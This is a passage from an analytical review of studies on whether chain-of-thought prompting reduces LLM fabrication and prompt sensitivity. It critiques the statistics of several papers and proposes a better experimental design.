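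One of the paper's success stories shows how easily such an answer can pass as correct. LLaMA 2 first wrote that Marie Curie invented penicillin. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that she discovered radioactivity with Pierre Curie, and the paper marks this as corrected. But Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, so the second answer is still a fabrication, though it is closer to the truth and more plausible.

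### Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability

Anh-Hoang and colleagues define two scores to separate the prompt's contribution to fabrication from the model's. Prompt Sensitivity (PS) is the mean absolute deviation of one model's fabrication rates under the different prompts, written as a fraction, so a score of 0.06 means 6 percentage points. PS does not detect changes in individual answers that leave the fabrication rate the same. Model Variability (MV) is the mean absolute deviation of fabrication rates for one prompt across several models.

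The paper does not list each model's rate under each prompt, but the rates averaged over all five models can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the three prompt types between vague and chain-of-thought each had a rate of 26.3%. The mean is then 27.1%, and the five rates differ from it by 11.2, 9.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 points. The average difference is about 4.5 points, so PS is 0.045. Without the vague prompt, the mean falls to 24.3% and PS to about 0.031, so the same models appear almost a third less sensitive.

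Anh-Hoang and colleagues then sort the models into four categories. A model with high PS and low MV is "prompt-dominant", one with low PS and high MV is "model-dominant", one that is high on both is "mixed-origin", and one that is low on both is "unclassified", which they attribute to noise. They set the boundary between low and high at the median of the five models' scores, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV.

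| Model | Fabrication rate (%) | PS | MV | Published category | Category under the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3 | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8 | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin | Unclassified |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2 | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin | Mixed-origin |
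| Gwen | 26.7 | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin | On both boundaries |

Mistral is below both medians, so by the paper's rule it should be unclassified. Gwen's scores are the medians, so its category depends on how one treats a tie. Mistral misses the PS boundary by only 0.001. That difference is not meaningful, because with 900 independent responses per prompt, chance alone would typically produce a PS of about 0.01 even if all five prompts worked equally well.

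Median cut-offs also make the categories relative. Some models will nearly always count as highly sensitive, even if every score is tiny, and adding a sixth model could change the label of an existing model whose behaviour has not changed.

### Why the scores do not assign blame

Model Variability (MV) has a more basic problem. Its formula compares models on a fixed prompt, which gives one score per prompt, but the paper reports one score per model. The authors may have measured how far each model's fabrication rate was from the average across models. If so, a model would score high for fabricating either much less or much more than average. DeepSeek has the highest MV and the lowest fabrication rate, so its "model-dominant" label may partly reflect that it fabricated less than the others. LLaMA 2 does not seem to fit this explanation, however, because it has the lowest MV even though its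 overall rate is the furthest from the average.

Neither score reflects the fabrication rate itself. If five models all fabricated in 90% of their responses under every prompt, PS and MV would both be zero and the framework would class the fabrications as noise. More likely, the models would all lack the same facts or have learned the same errors. Models train on much of the same text, and TruthfulQA's questions are designed to target misconceptions that are common in it. It is therefore unsafe to infer that fabrications shared by different models point to the prompt, as Anh-Hoang and colleagues suggest they do.

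The paper's labels for single answers have a similar problem. Given an instruction prompt, DeepSeek wrote that Pluto is the largest planet in the solar system. Given a few-shot prompt, it correctly wrote that Pluto is a dwarf planet. The paper classes the error as internal to the model, although its own protocol classes a fabrication as prompt-related if it disappears when the prompt changes.

A single false answer cannot be divided into a share due to the prompt and a share due to the model, because every response comes from p(y | x, θ), which depends on the prompt and the weights together. A rectangle's area likewise cannot be divided into a share due to its width and a share due to its height. An experiment can measure how much fabrication rates vary between a given set of prompts and how much they vary between a given set of models. But the result applies only to those sets, and a tester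 can raise the prompts' share by adding a worse prompt.

A prompt may also work differently on different models, and Anh-Hoang and colleagues propose a Joint Attribution Score to measure this:

JAS = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Hᵢⱼ − H̄ⱼ)(Hᵢⱼ − H̄ᵢ) / (σ_P σ_M)

Hᵢⱼ is the rate for prompt i on model j, H̄ⱼ is that model's average over the n prompts, and H̄ᵢ is that prompt's average over the m models. The standard deviations across prompts and models are σ_P and σ_M. They interpret a positive score as a sign that some combinations of prompt and model amplify fabrication.

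The score cannot support that interpretation, because it is never negative. To see why, write each rate as

Hᵢⱼ = μ + pᵢ + mⱼ + gᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, pᵢ is the prompt's average effect, mⱼ is the model's average effect and gᵢⱼ is whatever remains for that combination. The two brackets in the JAS formula become (pᵢ + gᵢⱼ) and (mⱼ + gᵢⱼ). Multiplying them out gives four terms, and three of them sum to zero over all prompts and models because the effects are deviations from averages. Only the sum of gᵢⱼ² remains. Any interaction therefore makes the score positive, even if it consists of a chain-of-thought prompt helping one model far more than the rest.

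### No test of whether chain-of-thought reduces prompt sensitivity

The experiment gives weak evidence that chain-of-thought prompting lowers the average fabrication rate, and almost no evidence about whether it makes that rate depend less on wording. PS measures how much a model's fabrication rate depends on which of the five prompt types is used. A model could have a high PS because chain-of-thought works very well on it, yet still fabricate at quite different rates when the chain-of-thought prompt is worded differently.

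Anh-Hoang and colleagues report that LLaMA 2's Conditional Prompt Sensitivity was 0.15 under vague prompts and 0.06 with chain-of-thought prompting, but it is unclear what these figures measure. They define Conditional Prompt Sensitivity as the average of PS over all the models. Their formula averages over every prompt and every model, so it cannot produce a separate value for one prompt type. The figures could measure variation within each type if the team had tested several vague prompts and several chain-of-thought prompts, but they describe no such groups. The figures might instead be the distances of two single rates from LLaMA 2's average. In that case, 0.06 would mean that the chain-of-thought rate was 6 percentage points from the average, and would not show how much that rate changes when someone rewords the prompt.

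### A design that could answer the question

The question is still useful because a deployer has to choose between improving a prompt and replacing a model. An experiment could inform that choice by running several wordings of each prompt type on every model, with the same questions each time.

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, offers a suitable experimental design. It estimates how well a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate how appropriately language learners express themselves. Each model rates every response several times with each prompt. A test of fabrication could use the same design, with benchmark questions in place of learners' responses and judgements of true or false in place of ratings.

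The prompt variants must differ only in wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to share the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One variant therefore cannot mention Bern while another mentions Geneva. Direct and chain-of-thought prompts also cannot count as variants of each other, since they ask for different amounts of reasoning. They should be two fixed prompt types, each with its own wordings. If one type permits the model to abstain, the other should too, or the comparison will mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of abstention.

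For each model, the tester can then estimate two separate effects. The change in the average fabrication rate is the mean over the chain-of-thought wordings minus the mean over the direct wordings. The change in prompt sensitivity requires an estimate of how much the rate varies within each type after removing random variation between runs:

σ² = V − U/k

V is the variance of the rates for the different wordings, each averaged over k runs, and U is the variance between single runs of the same wording. Suppose k is 3 and single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, so U is 9. If the averaged rates for the direct wordings have a standard deviation of 6 points, the estimate V − U/k is 36 − 3 = 33, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.7 points between wordings once run-to-run noise is removed. If the averaged rates for the chain-of-thought wordings have a standard deviation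 of 3 points, the estimate is 9 − 3 = 6, or about 2.4 points. In this invented example, chain-of-thought prompting would reduce prompt sensitivity by more than half, regardless of its effect on the average rate.

Repeating a prompt is no substitute for testing other wordings. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out, any effect specific to one combination of prompt and model recurs in every run, so close agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that combination. Running three seeds therefore did not show whether Anh-Hoang and colleagues' results would hold for other chain-of-thought prompts.

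Adding questions may not help much either. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) illustrates this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. With one prompt wording and one sample of questions, the reliability of comparisons between four models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated reliability rose only to 0.021 with unlimited questions, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings, because the wording affected different models in different ways. Fabrication rates may behave differently from probe scores, but wherever the effect of wording depends on the model, adding questions can't remove the error that comes from using a single wording.

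The analysis should also treat prompt types differently from wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crosses models with three families of prompts, one of them chain-of-thought, and treats the families as a sample of all common prompting strategies. That suits its claim that prompt choice accounts for little of the variance compared with other sources. But a deployer deciding whether to adopt chain-of-thought prompting needs to know the effect of that particular strategy, so the analysis should estimate it directly and treat only the wordings as a sample.

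Anh-Hoang and colleagues describe a statistical model that comes close to this, with a separate effect on the fabrication rate for each language model, each prompt and each combination of the two, but they report no estimates from it. They could have extended it to cover different wordings of each prompt type without running a larger experiment. Two prompt types, ten wordings of each, five models, 75 questions and three runs come to 22,500 responses, the same number as in the original design.

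## Experiments that change the wording and compare the answers

Two recent studies give very different impressions of how much prompt sensitivity there is for a step-by-step prompt to reduce. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, conclude that much of the sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, conclude that meaning-preserving changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. Both conclusions can be right because the two teams changed different parts of the prompt and measured different things.

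### Sensitivity created by grading

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write 12 versions of the prompt template, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the wording of the request for an answer. The questions stayed the same. The team then graded each multiple-choice test in two ways. The traditional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and counted the most probable one as its answer, without using a written reply. In the other method, the model wrote a reply, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

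This choice made a large difference for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 values with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also made the rankings of the four open models steadier, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

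Grading by fixed rules isn't always this fragile. For MATH, Hua and colleagues graded answers with a program that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The resulting rankings were about as stable as the judge's. A judge can also add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini graded its answers, but 2.0 points when it graded them itself.

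The switch to a judge also allowed the models to reason before answering, because they wrote replies instead of having their option probabilities compared. On GPQA, Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore any explanation, which suggests that some replies contained one. Part of Gemma's stability may therefore come from the unprompted reasoning that Ariel and colleagues measured. If so, the comparison is indirect evidence that reasoning reduces prompt sensitivity, but the experiment can't separate that effect from better grading.

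Hua and colleagues also had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all correct or all incorrect. The team takes this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but for the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. That share was 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's average accuracy barely changed, and 48% on GPQA.

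### Typing errors and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted typos and extra spaces, removed common words such as "of", put punctuation or blank lines around the text, added personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. They tested six open models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for the two commercial models, in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose.

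| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Common words removed | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Quotation marks around the text | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Persona added | 0.96 | 4.01 |
| Paraphrase with different words | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| Paraphrase with different sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.07 | 4.55 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered no open model's score by more than 1.2 points. GPT-5 was the exception, but the effect varied so much between benchmarks that the 95% confidence interval for its largest paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Corrupting the spelling or spacing hurt every model. This agrees with Liu and Chu's finding that typing errors generally disturb a model's internal states more than paraphrases do.

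By default, each word had a 50% chance of containing a typing error, which produced far more errors than most users would make, but people and a GPT-5 judge found that nearly all the altered questions could still be answered. The judge examined 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of alteration and rejected only five, such as one where a split had broken up the phrase "greater than".

Grading failures probably account for part of the largest losses. The headline drop of about 21 points comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when the text had five quotation marks at each end. With solved examples in the prompt as well, it fell from 33.13% to 10.67%. Most of these questions have four or five options, so guessing would score between 20% and 25%. A model could hardly score as low as 10.67% unless many of its replies contained no answer that the scoring program could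 read. Brittlebench's program looks for a letter inside a special tag, so it can miss a correct answer given without the tag.

The GSM8K results raise the same suspicion. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.75% on the unaltered problems, less than the 56.9% that PaLM 540B reached in 2022, and its accuracy rose by almost 12 points when the prompt contained personas and similar additions. The additions more likely changed the format of the replies than improved the model's arithmetic.

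### Stable averages, unstable answers

*Brittlebench* also measures how often the correctness of individual answers changes. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given alteration and 0 if it does not. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

For each question, the model is right under some share of the alterations. V_item is the variance of that share across questions, so it reflects how hard the questions are for that model. V_prompt is the variance between alterations of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total variance.

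Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under every wording, 10 incorrectly under every wording, and 10 correctly under half of them. Its accuracy is 85%, and the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each of the 10 unstable questions has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so V_prompt is 0.025 and the brittleness score is about 20%. Two wordings would typically disagree on about 5 questions, but the average accuracy stays the same if each wording gains as many correct answers as it loses.

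This is how Hua and colleagues can find stable averages while Romanou and colleagues find unstable answers. Both studies also found that paraphrases written by a model, GPT-4o in each case, mostly have small effects on average accuracy. Romanou and colleagues note that a model may standardise the language and make questions easier. Paraphrases by a varied group of people might have larger effects.

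The brittleness score is about 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial ones. The score is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many questions the model always gets wrong. If the model in the example learned to answer the 10 questions it always gets wrong, its accuracy would rise to 95%, the total variance would fall to 0.0475 and the brittleness score would rise to 53%, although its 10 unstable questions would be unchanged. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high scores on MMLU and GPQA, where they think many models have reached similar levels of competence.

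A deployer controls the prompt template but not how customers spell, so the more useful test of chain-of-thought prompting is whether it protects against errors in the question.

### Chain-of-thought prompting on damaged questions

Romanou and colleagues ran this test on Claude Opus 4.5 with typing errors, missing common words and extra spaces, the three alterations that hurt its performance most. They compared its answers with and without chain-of-thought prompting on the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

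| Prompt | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, altered (%) | Drop (points) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 | 35% |
| With chain-of-thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 | 34% |

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or by about 15%. The paper reports a 17% reduction because it divides the 0.41-point difference by the new drop instead of the original one.

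Even the 15% figure may overstate the protection, because the alterations increased errors by about a third with or without chain-of-thought prompting. The error rate rose from 8.00% to 10.79% without it and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it. The model made fewer errors to begin with when it used chain-of-thought prompting, so the alterations added slightly fewer, about 24 per 1,000 questions instead of 28.

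Romanou and colleagues fitted a regression to 247,612 graded answers to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of the alterations depends on the type of prompt. They found an interaction of a little under one percentage point, reported as 0.007 (p = 0.006) in the text and 0.008 (p = 0.005) in the accompanying table. However, the pooled figures show almost no interaction when the effect is measured in odds of an error instead of percentage points, because the alterations multiplied the odds by 1.39 without chain-of-thought prompting and by 1.38 with it.

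The model answered 90.64% of the damaged questions correctly with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 92.00% of the clean questions without it. Based on these figures, a deployer might do better to run customers' messages through a spelling corrector than to use chain-of-thought prompting, provided that the corrector does not introduce mistakes of its own.

Several details make the size of the effect uncertain. The paper does not make clear how the prompt without chain-of-thought was worded, and the standard Brittlebench prompt already includes an instruction to analyse the question before responding. If the comparison used that prompt, both conditions allowed reasoning and the true effect could be larger. The analysis also excludes questions where the program could not extract an answer, so it does not count those failures. This may partly explain why the same three alterations lowered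 Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results but by less than 3 here. In a direct comparison on 83,870 questions, chain-of-thought prompting corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 2.3 points. This is larger than the gain on either the original or the altered questions in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Damaged questions also led to slightly worse reasoning, lowering its average rating by 2 to 3 points when GPT-5 scored it from 0 to 100 for qualities such as coherence and completeness. Correct answers tended to come with better-rated reasoning. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects the model mainly when the reasoning itself is undamaged. This fits the theoretical point that a difference in wording can affect the reasoning steps and, through them, the answer. But GPT-5 was given the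 correct answer while rating and may have marked down reasoning that led to a different one, so the link between reasoning quality and correctness is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Models that reason anyway

A prompt can add less to a reasoning model than to other models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an expert instructor and should identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong option with a reason, and then confirm its choice. The third demanded only the letter of the correct answer.

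Accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts for any of the models. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Asking for a single letter did not significantly reduce accuracy because the models reason before they write the visible reply. When Ku turned off that reasoning in the settings of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points.

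These prompts are of different types, so the experiment does not test paraphrases or typing errors. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a prompt to improve them. Ku used a statistical test to show that the strongest models' scores differed by less than 2 points between prompts. But a model that errs on 1.2% of questions could make more than twice as many errors with another prompt and still stay within that margin.

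A short test can mislead deployers about how much a prompt helps. On a separate exam of 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, one of the smaller models, scored 53.2% with the plain prompt, 59.7% with the prescribed procedure and 70.1% when it had to give only a letter. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the 1,037 questions, where the scores were 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

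### The same prompt, asked again

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting can make this inconsistency worse. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight models the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times under each prompt. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation or thinking.

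Chain-of-thought prompting generally raised average accuracy among the five models that were not trained to reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. But when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points, GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other three got significantly worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro losing 17.2 points. For the three reasoning models, average accuracy rose or fell by about 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1 points on the stricter measure.

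Reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it answers correctly every time. Suppose a model with a direct prompt always answers five easy questions correctly and answers five harder ones correctly 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. With reasoning, it answers the easy questions correctly 97% of the time and the hard ones 50% of the time, which raises the average to 73.5%. But the chance of answering an easy question correctly 25 times in a row is now 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, so the expected number of questions answered correctly all 25 times falls from five to slightly over two. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning does introduce occasional errors on easy questions.

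This is variation between runs, not prompt sensitivity, because every run used the same prompt. The institute's summary reports, without giving figures, that different versions of the chain-of-thought prompt had negligible effects, whereas Kojima and colleagues found a 33-point gap between trigger sentences in 2022. A method that makes runs less consistent can still appear to increase prompt sensitivity if a tester runs each wording only once.

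Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, used a different measure of consistency and found the opposite effect. They ran ten prompting methods 30 times each on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, using six tasks that included puzzles, programming and questions that require several facts. Their noise score, which rises with the variance of a method's total score between runs, was 3.91 for direct answers and 2.71 for chain-of-thought prompting. This does not contradict Meincke and colleagues' results, because individual answers can change while the total stays steady.

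The noise score rose to 8.11 for self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning and takes a vote. This is surprising because voting should make answers steadier. Part of the explanation may be that replies on most of the tasks were limited to 200 or 300 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. Potatmitis and colleagues also found that the original prompts and answer-reading programs had lost many correct answers. After they improved both, the average score rose from 0.106 to 0.313 for direct answers and from 0.276 to 0.398 for chain-of-thought prompting, whose advantage halved from 0.170 to 0.085. Poor grading can therefore exaggerate the benefit of reasoning as well as the effect of wording.

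The improvements raised scores but did not make runs more consistent, and neither did higher reasoning effort in three newer models. Setting the temperature to zero made no clear difference in the three methods tested, all of which were more elaborate than plain chain-of-thought prompting.

Some of the variance that *Brittlebench* attributes to alterations may be random. When Potatmitis and colleagues broke down the variance in scores for individual questions, about a quarter remained after they had accounted for the benchmark, the method or model, the question and their combinations. The prompts did not change between runs, so much of that quarter is probably random variation. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues attribute a similar share to alterations for the commercial models, but they ran each alteration only once. The studies used different models and settings, so one figure can't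 be subtracted from the other, but Romanou and colleagues rightly describe theirs as an upper bound. Their finding that average accuracy fell is more reliable, because random changes mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of questions.

### Evidence from older models

Some earlier results suggested that chain-of-thought prompting increases sensitivity. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, altered parts of each input and counted how often the model's answer changed. If a model receives an original input and n altered ones, and its most common answer appears f times, the sensitivity is

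s = 1 − f/(n + 1)

With ten altered inputs and a most common answer that appears eight times, s is 1 − 8/11, or about 0.27. Compared with a plain instruction, chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy from 0.711 to 0.729 across three models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003. But it also raised average sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.270, with an increase in each model.

This result was unusual in their data, where prompts that gave higher accuracy generally gave lower sensitivity. But Lu and colleagues did not require their alterations to preserve meaning. One task asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and changing a few words can turn an ungrammatical sentence into a grammatical one. The model should then change its answer, but the formula counts that change as sensitivity. Their main results also used random sampling, which produced higher sensitivity than greedy decoding. The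 finding is therefore weak evidence that chain-of-thought prompting makes answers depend more on wording.

By contrast, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, chain-of-thought prompting made saliency scores more stable when the prompt changed. These scores estimate how strongly each input word influences the output. Chain-of-thought prompting did not generally make the model more accurate, and stable saliency scores do not guarantee stable answers.

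### Wrong options and false statements

Most of these experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not how often the model fabricates. A model that has to choose a letter can't abstain, so a lucky guess is scored the same as a known answer. Grading only the letter also misses false statements in the reasoning. *Brittlebench* uses even TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, where the model has to recognise a true statement rather than write one.

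Measures of correctness also miss some of the variation that matters for fabrication. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all wrong, so the model would appear perfectly stable in a test that records only right or wrong. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their score misses changes from one incorrect answer to another.

Hua and colleagues come closest to measuring fabrication with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer in their own words. For 88% of the sampled questions, GPT-4.1 mini was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12, the highest share of any benchmark in the study. That may partly reflect questions that the model got wrong every time, possibly with a different false answer for each template. *Brittlebench* offers little evidence that reasoning helps with this kind of question. Chain-of-thought prompting brought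 only limited gains in accuracy on TruthfulQA, though Romanou and colleagues suggest that the model may already have been close to its ceiling there.

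## Tests on factual questions: when reasoning lowers the rate of false answers

In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without documents or search, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so a tester can measure the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this setting works in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning off, the template inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model answers directly. The setting can therefore be changed at deployment without retraining, but changing it has a much larger effect than adding "think step by step" to a prompt, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

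### Single facts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, changed the reasoning setting on six models. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Most of the models were prompted to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and its grades differed from human ones in only 2 of 300 sampled cases. The paper's "hallucination ratio" is the share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly, which is the same as the fabrication rate except that it doesn't count false statements in the reasoning before the answer.

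Each cell gives the figure with reasoning off, then on. The last column is the false answers divided by all attempted answers.

| Model | Correct (%) | False (%) | False among attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 62 → 64 |
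| Qwen3 8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 92 → 91 |

Reasoning lowered the fabrication rate in four models and raised it in two, but only the two GPT-5 models became much more accurate when they answered. The other four mainly changed how often they answered. Qwen3 8B attempted 33% of the questions instead of 81%, which cut its fabrication rate by 47 percentage points and slightly reduced its number of correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash increased the share of questions it attempted by 29 points, with correct answers rising by about 10 points and false ones by 19.

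Some of these comparisons are imperfect. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal effort setting, which produced no reasoning tokens on average. Gemini's budget of 256 reasoning tokens cut some of its reasoning short. Claude received a different prompt in each mode, and only the reasoning prompt told it to use its whole reasoning budget.

Results on SimpleQA Verified also vary by model. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, built this set of 1,000 questions by removing wrong labels, duplicates and topical imbalances from the original. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B scored 4.1% on it with reasoning off and 4.6% with reasoning on, a difference of about five questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports a larger gain, from 20.6% to about 28%. Wang's and Gekhman's teams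 measured accuracy without counting abstentions separately, so their results don't give a fabrication rate.

An average gain can also hide losses on individual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reasoning corrected Qwen3 8B's answers to 11.7% of questions but made correct answers wrong on another 7.5%. For the larger Qwen3 32B, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. Both models sampled answers randomly with and without reasoning, so some answers would probably have changed between two runs in the same mode.

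### Questions that combine several facts

FRAMES, another test that Zhao and colleagues used, has 824 questions that often require several facts. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that answers directly has to work out both the year and the album without writing anything down. With reasoning, it can first write that Picasso died in 1973. It then has to recall which album Pink Floyd released in 1973, a much more familiar association, which leads to *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

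The results on FRAMES are more favourable to reasoning. The setting again changed from off to on.

| Model | Correct (%) | False (%) | False among attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 42 → 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 74 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 60 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 45 → 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 89 → 69 |
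| Qwen3 14B | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 81 → 65 |

With reasoning, every model gave more correct answers, and a smaller share of its answers were false. GPT-5's fabrication rate still rose by 5 percentage points across all questions, because it attempted 80% of them instead of 25%. Most deployers would accept that increase in exchange for 50 more correct answers per 100 questions, but a deployer for whom any false answer is very harmful might not.

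The number of facts in a question does not reliably predict how much reasoning helps. HotpotQA requires models to combine facts, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy less there (2.7 points) than on TriviaQA (4.2 points). Gekhman and colleagues likewise found no sign that reasoning helped more on the SimpleQA Verified questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, though there were few such questions, so their estimates are imprecise.

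### Asking for steps and switching reasoning on

The studies above all changed a setting, while Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the setting and the prompt separately. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI reasoning model, scored 45.2% on TriviaQA when they forced an empty reasoning block and 60.1% when it reasoned as usual. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score only to 61.2%. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, the three scores were 24.6%, 30.7% and 32.0%. The phrase also raised GPT-5.2's scores by about a point on each test. Across the four models tested and both tests, it added 0.8 points on average, which is about the gain a deployer should expect from adding it to a model that already reasons.

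Chain-of-thought prompting might help models more when they would otherwise answer directly, but the evidence is mixed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. They turned on reasoning with a setting in the Gemini and GPT-5 models, and with a chain-of-thought prompt in GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, a family of small open Google models. The setting generally made models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, and more likely to do so nearly every time. The prompt gave GPT-4.1 modest gains on both measures. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion weights or more, it made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct answers less likely.

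The drop in consistency resembles what Meincke and colleagues found on science questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest that better recall may require training the model to reason, which a prompt can't do. They acknowledge that the models also differ in size, data and other training, so the comparison does not prove that training to reason is the cause.

The same experiment also tested prompt sensitivity by using two versions of each question, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more conversational. In 104 comparisons across models, question types and both reasoning modes, the wording made no significant difference to the success rate. Reasoning therefore had little difference in average accuracy to remove, though individual answers may still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

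### Giving a reasoning model more time

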